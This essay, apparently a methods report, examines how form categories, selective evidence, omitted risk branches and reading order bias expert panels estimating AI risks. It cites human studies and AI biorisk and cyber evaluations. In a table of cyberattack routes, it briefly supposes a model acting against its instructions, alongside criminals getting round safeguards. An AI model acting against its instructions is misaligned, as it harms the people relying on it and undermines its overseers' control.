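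The wording of a question can have the same effect without any boxes. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses the question of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. If the wording brings to mind "hotter" and "not hotter", people may start from a probability of 1/2. If it makes them compare Sunday with each of the other days, they may start from 1/7.

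*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to obtain probabilities from experts, lists the tendency to spread probability evenly across categories among the biases that organisers should try to reduce. This bias makes likely categories look less likely than the expert believes, and unlikely ones more likely. Overstating the unlikely categories is the more important error for a panel on catastrophic risk.

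*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all outcomes are equally likely. In simplified form,

answer = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × equal share

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the person leans towards equal shares. Take a panelist who believes that a catastrophe has a 3% probability, with an invented λ of 0.3:

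| Boxes on the form | Equal share for catastrophe | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 | 17% |
| Five levels of harm, the top one catastrophic | 1/5 | 8% |
| Seven levels, the top three catastrophic | 3/7 | 15% |
| Ten levels, the top one catastrophic | 1/10 | 5% |

Her belief is the same in every row, but her total for catastrophe would nearly double if an organiser split the top level of a five-level scale into three to get more detail about the worst outcomes.

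*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts each distributed 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm for each risk in their field. An equal split would give catastrophe 20%. An expert with a λ of 0.5 who believed the chance of catastrophe was only 1% would answer halfway between the two, at 10.5%. In the study, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%.

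The published averages give some evidence against such a strong lean. An equal split would produce a mean severity of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, but the five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. Experts also gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. If everyone leaned equally towards 20%, this would have slightly lowered those two figures. The form alone therefore probably doesn't explain the experts' concern about these risks.

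The lower figures are harder to interpret. Experts gave each of the 24 risks, on average, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce them. The list includes exposure to toxic content. It also includes risks to the welfare of AI systems, which experts found hard to rate and which had no suitable category on the severity scale. An expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still answer 5% with a λ of 0.25, and people may well lean more towards equal shares when they don't know how to answer. But a few very worried experts could also have produced these averages. If one expert in ten answered 50% and the rest answered zero, the average would be 5%.

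The study's data are public, so someone could check how many experts put exactly 20 points in every box, and whether the medians are much lower than the averages. A better test would randomly give half of a new panel the five-level form and the other half a form with the top level split into three. The three parts should add up to the same total as the single level, unless the experts lean towards equal shares.

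The positions of the boundaries also matter. The organisers first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey thought this was too low because some AI-related risks already exceed that amount each year. The organisers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. An expert who expected $50 billion in losses had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic", though neither was correct. The study acknowledges this gap and warns that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

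The Delphi estimates also differ from LEAP's partly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. For the Delphi experts, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths.

The Delphi organisers described the mitigations in a single sentence because a more specific scenario, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, might have anchored the experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. As a result, different experts may have imagined different policies. The organisers accepted another possible anchor for convenience when they filled in each expert's earlier answers in the second and third rounds. An expert who had split her points evenly in September could leave the split unchanged in November.

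## Evidence included and evidence left out

Someone has to choose which true findings go into a briefing packet, and that choice can shape a panel's answer even if none of the numbers are misleading. Two surveys of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute give an idea of how much one finding can matter.

### A test and a trial

In the 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. One of the thirteen abilities surveyed that produced the full rise was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The researchers then checked how virologists score on the test and found that models had already reached that level, which the median respondent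 hadn't expected until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, identifies the model as OpenAI's o3.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined what people can do with language models in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well, including o3. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks.

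For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's result before it came out. Their median guesses were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry's team also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models.

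| What respondents learned or assumed | Median before | Median after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model matches top virologists on the test (assumed) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| Novices with models did no better in the trial (learned) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| In a new trial, 25% succeed with models and 5% without (assumed) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus (assumed) | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
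| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders (assumed) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

If an organiser gave one panel only the test result and another only the trial, and both reacted as these respondents did, the panels would end at 1.5% and 0.2%. That is a 7.5-fold difference, even though o3 featured in both studies and every sentence in both packets was true. The last two rows suggest that describing a dangerous capability without the safeguards around it could triple a panel's estimate.

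The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, so the ratio of 7.5 is only a rough guide. The 1.5% was an answer to a hypothetical question, while the 0.2% followed real news. The later group included people of different backgrounds, and its question also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage. Those respondents saw one another's forecasts along with the trial result, and no comparison group went three months without hearing the result, so some of the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% may have come from other respondents' numbers or from other news. Estimates also varied far more between individual respondents than they would between the two packets. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

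The starting estimates in the later survey are odd, too. The institute had already published the finding about o3 when Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, first approached it in August 2025. If the earlier experts had meant their 1.5% literally, forecasters who knew about o3 should have started near 1.5%, but their median was 0.3%, the same as before. Some may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided that a test a model could pass so soon was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought, since it is easy to say a result would be alarming and then find reasons not to be alarmed when it happens.

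An expert who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models passed can't have thought that passing was more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The news about o3 should have surprised her, and her answers imply that it should have raised her estimate fivefold. If she stays at 0.3%, organisers should ask whether she has changed her mind about the test or had never thought through her answer to the hypothetical. Only a change of mind about the test would justify keeping her estimate the same.

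Small changes in the outbreak forecasts after the trial are easier to defend. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, while the forecasting question covered outbreaks in 2028, including those caused by laboratory accidents. Respondents lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could produce a virus much more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

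### Two true summaries of one trial

An organiser who includes the trial still has to decide which of its results to report. The organiser could report that language models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and that slightly fewer people succeeded with them than without. The organiser could equally report that the group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that models make success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

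"No significant difference" is weak evidence here because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If models had no effect, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. A panelist who reads only "no significant difference" should therefore shift her odds towards "no effect" and away from "doubled odds" by a factor of about 1.5 (0.95/0.64). The actual counts, four and five, favour "no effect" a little more strongly, by about 2.4 to 1, but neither ratio is enough to settle the matter.

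The more worrying summary relies on a combined analysis that the researchers turned to only after seeing how few people had finished. They had chosen the main outcome in advance, so a careful reader would give the combined analysis less weight. Its range also includes no effect. A fair packet would need perhaps four sentences to give the counts, the chance of missing a real effect and the combined estimate, and to say which analysis the researchers had planned.

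It would also need to explain why the test and the trial lead to different conclusions. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the questions in biology tests, while novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to one, so more practised users might have done better. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

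Panelists should also know that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them, which leaves little room for a funder to influence the result. A panelist who learns about the funding but not these precautions may trust the trial too little.

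### Reading one side of a case

Panelists usually know that a packet is incomplete. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for missing evidence, using short summaries of six legal disputes. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments. Others read the background and only one side's arguments, and the experimenters told them repeatedly that the "jurors" had read both. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

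Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes out of 20. Those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. The predictions differed even though the arguments added no facts to the background and anyone could have roughly guessed the other side's case. In another version, students watched videos of actors delivering longer closing speeches, and the predictions were 12.6 and 7.7, a gap of almost five votes. A presentation by a company's safety team may well be more persuasive than the same points in a document.

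The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. One-sided readers gave narrower ranges than people who had read both sides, even though their predictions were no more accurate and sometimes less so. Seeing both sides makes people less confident, presumably because a one-sided story is more coherent. But when Brenner and colleagues asked a later group, 60% said it would make them more confident. Organisers who see a panel agree on a narrow range might take it as a sign of good evidence, when the packet may have left out all the conflicting evidence.

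One-sided arguments had the largest effect on questions where both sides had strong and equally persuasive cases. Panels are likely to face such questions, since an organiser has little reason to pay for a panel when the evidence all points one way.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty for an AI panel, because a panelist can know that a packet leaves out evidence without knowing what that evidence shows. The students could work out the missing arguments from the background, but nobody could deduce the result of the laboratory trial from o3's test score. Most forecasters who tried to predict it were badly wrong, and the virologists were furthest off, with median guesses of 30% and 40%.

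### Forgetting what isn't shown

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used numbers instead of arguments so he could calculate exactly how far people should correct for missing evidence. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding others if fewer than three agreed, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

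In one round, a participant saw 150 and guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but two are missing, and both must be below 100. The possible low numbers are 50, 70 and 90, so the best guess for each missing number is 70. That brings the average of all six down to 110. The median answer was 120. A comparison group had the same information but didn't have to remember that numbers were missing, because the computer displayed a 70 for each one. Its median answer was 110.

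Most participants could do the calculation, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. He concludes that the missing numbers mostly didn't come to mind. Harder arithmetic made people more likely to ignore them, even when it was just as easy to work out what was missing. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help. If the same applies to panels, panelists working through a long, technical packet could be less likely to think about what it omits.

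About 60% of participants were best described as either making the full correction or making none. If a panel of 21 in Enke's round had 11 members who corrected fully and answered 110, and ten who ignored the missing numbers and answered 130, the median would be 110. If one of the 11 switched, it would be 130. An organiser who published only the median would hide the split and how close the panel came to the other answer. A histogram with two humps would give the organiser a reason to ask each group what it had assumed about the missing evidence.

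The same neglect appears when nobody has deliberately selected the evidence. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of it in an investment game in which people learned from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the others were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so those projects' results never appear in the record. A panel that judges AI models by incidents involving released models has a similar problem, since developers sometimes hold back models they consider dangerous.

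### Risk models with missing branches

The risk model in a packet can also be incomplete. Engineers often draw risk models as fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and branch into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied one for a car that won't start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of car mechanics saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three main branches missing.

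The mechanics with the shorter tree should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have. The incomplete diagram distorted their answers even though they knew that cars have batteries and ignition systems. Their expertise did help, since people who weren't mechanics did worse.

The mechanics had to account for 100 failures, so any cases missing from "all other problems" ended up in the branches they could see. A panel estimating a total risk has no such constraint, and the missing probability can simply disappear. Take a panelist who, with a full list in front of her, would give the following chances of a major cyberattack that uses a certain model:

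| Route | With the full list | With two routes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals get round the safeguards | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Someone steals the model | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The developer's own staff misuse it | 0.3% | not listed |
| The model acts against its instructions | 0.3% | not listed |
| Anything else | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Total | 2.0% | 1.7% |

In the right-hand column, she moves half of the missing 0.6% into "anything else", as the mechanics did. Her total would be 1.4% if she moved none of it, and 1.2% if the form had no row for "anything else".

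Leaving something out can also push an estimate up. In a model that multiplies the probabilities of an attack's steps, a missing step makes success look too likely. The earlier attack, with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, succeeds 5% of the time, but leaving out the last step would raise the estimate to 20%. Someone checking a developer's risk model should therefore look for missing routes if the total seems low and missing steps if it seems high, though a thorough check would look for both.

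Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A risk model that has five rows for misuse by criminals and one for theft of the AI model may therefore draw attention to criminals, even if all its numbers are correct. The researchers found that adding detail to the whole tree made little difference, so a longer risk model doesn't necessarily produce a higher estimate.

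Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". Missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Each explanation would call for a different change to a briefing packet. A fuller list would help panelists who forget causes, and definitions would help those confused by the headings. Trust is harder to address, because a developer knows its model better than anyone else and so seems likely to have thought of everything. In that case, organisers should ask panelists to list routes to harm themselves before showing them the developer's list. They could then merge the lists and ask for probabilities on the combined list.

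### Opposed briefs and independent editors

Courts deal with one-sided evidence by hearing both sides, and a panel could do the same. The developer would write a brief arguing that the risk is low, and a critic would write one arguing that it is high. In the experiments by Brenner and colleagues, people who read both sides were less confident than those who read one, and usually at least as accurate. The gain in accuracy was modest, with readers of both sides missing the true share of jurors by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for those who read only the plaintiff's arguments and 18 for those who read only the defendant's.

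Briefs of equal length also make the evidence look evenly balanced, which it may not be. If nine good studies point one way and one poor study points the other, two polished essays will hide the imbalance. A weak brief can even push readers away from the view it supports. In other experiments with legal disputes, people who heard a weak case for one side often became more confident that the other side was right. So organisers who recruit a poorly informed critic might end up with a lower risk estimate than if they had recruited nobody.

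In opposed briefs on the laboratory trial, one advocate would quote the 5.2% and 6.6% and the other would quote the 1.4-fold estimate. Panelists would then have to reconstruct the trial from two partial accounts, when a neutral summary could have given them all the figures. Opposed briefs are more useful for disagreements about interpretation, such as whether results with novices apply to trained biologists.

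To keep the summary neutral, organisers can appoint an editor who has no stake in the answer and who decides which kinds of study to include before seeing any results. The editor might accept every trial with human participants and every test that outsiders have run on the model or its predecessor, and list each rejected study with the reason. Reviewers of medical trials work in much the same way. Without such rules, an editor who already thinks the risk is small may in good faith judge the reassuring studies to be better designed.

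Even a careful editor makes judgement calls, such as how much space to give a test and a trial whose results conflict. Two editors could each build a packet from the same documents and compare the packets before the panel reads either. Where the packets differ, the panel probably needs both accounts. There seems to be no published test of whether independently edited packets lead AI panels to better estimates. An editor can also choose only among the documents she can obtain, so a developer can still decide which results reach her.

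### Listing what is missing

A list of missing evidence takes less work to prepare than a second brief, and the experiments support it more directly. Enke added a one-line hint to participants' screens and instructions, telling them to also pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is none, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

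Brenner's team got a similar result with a single question. Before predicting the votes, some readers who had seen only one side rated, on a five-point scale, how strong the other side's arguments would be compared with those they had read. The gap between the predictions of the two sides' readers shrank from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker. So it was more that they hadn't thought about its case until asked than that they had dismissed it.

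Asking people to write down reasons against their own view seems to work in much the same way. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were. Listing reasons against their chosen answer made their confidence more realistic, but listing reasons for it didn't.

For a packet that contains only the laboratory trial, a useful list might read as follows:

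- The trial tested no model released after August 2025.
- Participants were novices with four hours of training in using language models.
- The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one project.
- The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
- One of the models matched top virologists on a written test.

Organisers could then use Brenner's five boxes to ask each panelist, for each item, whether the missing evidence would probably raise or lower her estimate, and by how much. The answers would show whether she had considered the gap and help explain why two panelists with the same packet disagree.

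Enke's participants could work out that a missing number was probably about 70, but a panelist who learns from a list of omitted evidence that a developer ran three more trials still doesn't know what they found. How she should react depends on why they were left out. The missing trials probably resemble those in the packet if the organisers ran out of space and picked at random, but they may differ if someone chose which to show, and she would then need to consider that person's interests. The list should therefore give the reason for each omission wherever the organisers know it.

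The list can itself bias the panel. Naming ten frightening possibilities and one reassuring one makes the brief one-sided, and the fault-tree results suggest that splitting one worry into several items would make it seem larger. The outside editor should write the list, and the developer and a critic should both have a chance to add to it. The list can include only omissions that someone knows about, so it may miss the worst gaps.

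### Common data and separate roles

Earthquake specialists have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers. In the 1980s, two large American studies asked panels of experts about the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the eastern United States, and the two studies' average estimates for the same sites differed widely. The Department of Energy, the nuclear regulator and the electricity industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published guidelines in 1997. The committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

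Under its guidelines, the project team compiles a common data set before the experts start, and all of them base their estimates on it. This way, when two experts disagree, it is because they interpret the data differently and not because one has read a paper that the other missed. In the more elaborate versions of the process, the experts meet in a series of workshops to decide which questions and data matter, hear rival models from their supporters, and discuss preliminary estimates.

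SSHAC also separates roles that an ordinary panel tends to mix. An AI panel could divide them like this:

| Role in a seismic study | What the person does | Who could do it for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Explains a data set without arguing for a conclusion | Whoever ran the test or trial |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and answers challenges | The developer, and an outside critic |
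| Evaluator | Weighs all the data and models, including ones she dislikes | The panelists |
| Integrator | Combines the evaluations into one distribution | The organisers |
| Peer reviewer | Checks the process and whether the others considered everything relevant | People with no other role in the project |

A developer's engineer could then explain how a test works, and a colleague could argue that the result shows low risk, but neither would estimate the risk as a panelist. The same would apply to a critic who has campaigned against the model's release. The rule is hard to follow because many of the people who know enough about AI risk to serve as evaluators have already argued for a position in public. SSHAC lets an expert change roles, as long as everyone knows which role she is in. An evaluator who helped develop one of the models has to assess it by the same standards as its rivals.

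Averaging can't remove an error that every panelist picked up from the same packet. Separate packets would make such errors vary between panelists, but then nobody could tell whether panelists disagreed about the evidence or had just read different things. SSHAC's peer reviewers are meant to catch omissions in the common data while there is still time to correct them. An AI panel that adopts the shared packet without the reviewers would lack this protection against shared errors.

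A full seismic study can take years, while a developer may want to release a model within weeks. The guidelines allow simpler versions in which a small team does most of the work, and an AI panel could at least keep the developer out of the evaluator's role and ask someone uninvolved to look for gaps. Nobody knows how much this would improve accuracy. Seismic panels estimate ground shaking so rare that it may not occur at a given site for thousands of years, so there are few outcomes to check their estimates against.

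Earthquake records and geological surveys are also mostly public, but much of the evidence about a new AI model exists only inside the company that built it. A common data set would therefore need an agreement, made before anyone knows the test results, on what the developer must hand over.

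## The order in which evidence is read

Two panels can read the same documents and still give different answers if one reads an alarming test result first and the other reads it last. The order shouldn't matter to a careful reasoner, because each independent piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the total is the same in any order.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained why people depart from this in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person adjusts her current belief for the next item she reads, then uses the result as the starting point for the item after that:

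new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

The strength of an item of evidence runs from −1, for the strongest evidence against a claim, to +1, for the strongest evidence for it. In the simplest version, the reference point is zero. The item's weight depends on the person's current belief. If the item lowers the belief, its weight is the belief times the person's sensitivity to evidence, a number between 0 and 1. If the item raises the belief, its weight is the distance from the belief to 1, again times the person's sensitivity. Someone who is nearly sure of a claim therefore reacts strongly to evidence against it and barely to further evidence for it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

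Take a panelist with full sensitivity who puts the probability of some harm at 0.5, then reads one alarming item of strength +0.4 and one reassuring item of strength −0.4:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming item first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Reassuring item first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

The items are equally strong, so a careful reasoner would finish where she began, at 0.5. This panelist instead finishes on the side of whichever item she read last, a pattern psychologists call recency. With full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, here 0.16, so it grows as the opposing items get stronger. There is no gap when all the evidence points the same way. For example, two alarming items of 0.4 and 0.2 take her from 0.5 to 0.76 in either order.

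*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes another version of the formula, in which people expect evidence to reach a minimum strength and count weaker evidence against the claim. If the panelist's minimum is 0.3, an alarming item of strength 0.1 lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.4. A mild warning could have this effect if she reads it just after a dramatic one.

### When the first item wins

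The table applies to a panelist who updates after every item, as she must if the organisers ask for an estimate after each document. If they ask for only one estimate at the end, she may weigh the later items together and adjust her first impression once. In that case, the model predicts primacy, meaning that the earliest evidence counts most.

A long packet can have the same effect, because Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new items as a series goes on. If the panelist has full sensitivity to the first item and half to the second, she now ends at 0.56 when the alarming item comes first and at 0.44 when it comes last. With these strengths, the first item affects her final estimate more than the second whenever her sensitivity to the second is below about 0.71.

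Difficult material, by contrast, tends to produce a recency effect. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) explain in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* that people struggle to hold many complex items in mind at once, so they may update their estimate after each item even if nobody asks for interim estimates. An AI risk packet is usually both long and difficult, so the model doesn't clearly predict whether the first or last items will count more.

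### Auditors, doctors and tax advisers

Psychologists and accounting researchers have often tested the model on auditors, whose job is to judge a company from mixed evidence. Koch and colleagues recruited experienced auditors from a Big Four firm in Germany and gave them a file on a company in financial distress. The auditors estimated the probability that the company would stay in business for another twelve months, then read good and bad news about it in one of two randomly assigned orders.

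In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items and gave a new estimate after each. Those who read the good news last raised their estimates by an average of 8.4 percentage points in total, while those who read the bad news last lowered theirs by 4.0. In the second experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer items and gave a single estimate at the end. Estimates rose by an average of 0.8 points when the good news came last and fell by 10.9 when the bad news did. Order alone made a difference of 12.4 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second.

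Doctors show a similar recency effect. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998), 315 family physicians judged whether a young woman had a urinary tract infection. Her history and physical examination suggested that she did, but her laboratory results didn't. Physicians who read the history and examination last put the probability at 59.1%, compared with 50.9% for those who read them first. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996) found recency in another diagnosis, whether physicians gave one estimate or several. The single-estimate result contradicts the model, which predicts primacy in that case.

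Other results are less consistent. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments with 251 auditors. As the model predicts, order had no significant effect when the evidence was all good or all bad. Both experiments with mixed evidence produced recency when auditors gave an estimate after each item, but only one did when they gave a single estimate. Koch and colleagues also mention a 1993 study by Jane Kennedy in which auditors read eight items, gave one estimate and showed no recency. They attribute this to her simpler task, since her items averaged 13 words and theirs 73. That may be right, but a theory that allows either result depending on complexity is hard to refute unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as complex.

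Experience doesn't reliably protect against order effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that it reduced recency among auditors. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found the reverse among tax professionals: order influenced the experienced ones, while the client's preference influenced the inexperienced ones. In the first of the German experiments, knowing the company's industry helped but general auditing experience didn't. Training may not help much either. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency even after training meant to help participants.

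These order effects are smaller than the effect of a stated number. The German auditors' 12.4 points correspond to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.7, and the physicians' gap to a factor of 1.4. The earlier estimate for an average anchoring effect on a panel was a factor of 3.4, although that depended on an assumed spread of answers.

### Probabilities near zero

The German auditors in the first experiment started at around 54% on average, which left plenty of room to move either way. Koch and colleagues excluded anyone who started at 0% or 100%, because they could move in only one direction. A panelist who starts at 1% is nearly as limited, since their estimate can fall by at most one percentage point.

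The formula gives strange results for a panelist who starts at 1%. With full sensitivity, an alarming item of strength +0.4 takes her to 41%, while a reassuring item of the same strength takes her only to 0.6%. Evidence that would move a careful reasoner from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.3, so it should move her from 1% to 2.3%. Few panelists would jump to 41%, so organisers shouldn't use the formula to predict such a jump.

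The formula is more believable with a much lower sensitivity to alarming items. At a sensitivity of 0.02, the panelist would end at 1.1% with the alarming item first and 1.4% with it last. The gap is only 0.3 percentage points, but the second answer is 30% higher. The 0.02 is invented, though, and no experiment seems to measure order effects at such low probabilities. Applying the auditors' result in log-odds is simpler and would turn an answer of 1% into about 1.7%, but it assumes that people react to evidence the same way at 1% as at 50%.

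### Cyber tasks in rising order

In the Cybench workshop, experts estimated criminals' chances of creating malware with a language model's help. Some felt that going through the tasks from easiest to hardest had pushed their estimates up.

Malcolm Murray, one of the organisers, returned to the problem in a 2026 essay, where he compared human estimates with those from language models. The human estimates rise smoothly as tasks get harder, but the models' estimates don't, and Murray suspects that people impose the smooth pattern themselves.

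The workshop's figures fit this suspicion. Between them, the experts moved from one task to the next 22 times, and their final estimate rose 18 times, fell three times and stayed the same once. But it should mostly have risen anyway, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a language model that solves a hard Cybench task can nearly always solve the easier ones too, so it should be at least as useful to a criminal.

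Three estimates fell from one task to the next, so the order of the tasks didn't fully determine the answers. One expert went from 45% on the second task to 40% on the third, explaining that the third was more tedious and needed less creativity, although the fastest human team had taken three times as long on it. This expert had judged the task itself and disagreed with its place in the ranking. Every estimate rose on the last two tasks, which several experts thought were far more complex than the others.

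Language models are also a doubtful standard for comparison. If a model's estimates vary from task to task, they could reflect differences between the tasks or just noise. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every language model tested overreacted to evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), signs that a patient was getting worse moved estimates more than equally strong signs of improvement. The estimates had more room to rise than to fall, which explained part of this difference when the evidence was weak but did not explain it when the evidence was stronger.

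Only shuffling the tasks could show how much of the rise in estimates came from the tasks themselves and how much from their order. The experts' final estimates for the hardest task averaged 58%. If a similar group saw that task first and also averaged 58%, the rising order would have made little difference. If the group averaged 45%, the order would probably have added about 13 points. The organisers should rely mainly on each expert's answer to the first task she sees, because even in a shuffled list an easy task may look trivial straight after a hard one.

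The number of tasks could also matter. If experts tend to add a few points for each new task, ten tasks of rising difficulty would produce a higher final estimate than five, even if both series ended with the same task. An organiser could test this by giving some experts only the easiest and hardest tasks.

### A packet that opens with the developer's summary

A typical report puts a summary at the front and the details in an annex. Suppose a developer's summary is reassuring, with a strength of −0.4, and leaves out an alarming test result in the annex, with a strength of +0.4. A panelist whose estimate starts at 0.5 lowers it to 0.30 after reading the summary. If she then reads the annex with full sensitivity, she raises it to 0.58. If she is tired and has only half that sensitivity, she raises it to 0.44, and if she never opens the annex, it stays at 0.30.

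Putting the summary first could help the developer or hurt it, depending on how carefully panelists read the rest. The median LEAP expert spent less than nine minutes on each question, which isn't long enough to read a technical annex. If panelists are that rushed, moving a result to the back of the packet may have the same effect as leaving it out.

She may also count some evidence twice. If the summary reports a reassuring test and the annex describes the same test in full, adjusting by −0.4 each time lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.18, whereas a single adjustment would lower it to 0.30. Reading the annex first wouldn't prevent this. The summary should identify the test behind each claim so that she can recognise the result when she sees it again.

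Organisers could give each panelist the parts of the packet in a random order. In the first example, half the panel would then end at 0.42 and half at 0.58, and the average would be the correct 0.5. The individual answers would still be wrong, and the extra spread could look like real disagreement about the risk. Random order also can't correct a general overreaction to evidence. If panelists started at 1% and followed the formula with full sensitivity, the two orders would give 24% and 40%, and the average would be far too high. Organisers can shuffle only the parts that stand alone, because some documents make no sense until the reader has seen others.

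Asking for a single estimate at the end helps less than the model suggests. The auditors in the second German experiment gave one estimate after the background file and another after all eight items, and order still made a difference of 11.7 points. Panelists follow much the same sequence under the rule that they record an estimate before seeing the developer's figure. That rule is still worth keeping, but it won't stop the order of the remaining documents from affecting the second estimate.

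The alarming test result is more likely to appear in the summary if someone other than the developer writes it. Panelists would still read the summary first, so changing the writer affects what they read early on more than how much weight they give it. An outside editor could put a table of the main results, both alarming and reassuring, on the first page, with the size of each study. Panelists would then see the conflicting results together, which should make them easier to weigh as a whole, although nobody appears to have tested this on a panel estimating AI risk.

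Making panelists work through the evidence again may also help. Koch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which auditors showed less recency when they had to document their work or justify it to others. In their own second experiment, auditors who reported thinking harder also showed less recency, but the result was only marginally significant. Before the final estimate, organisers could ask each panelist to reread the main items and write a line on how far each should move her estimate. Including the main items from the annex would ensure that she opens it at least once.

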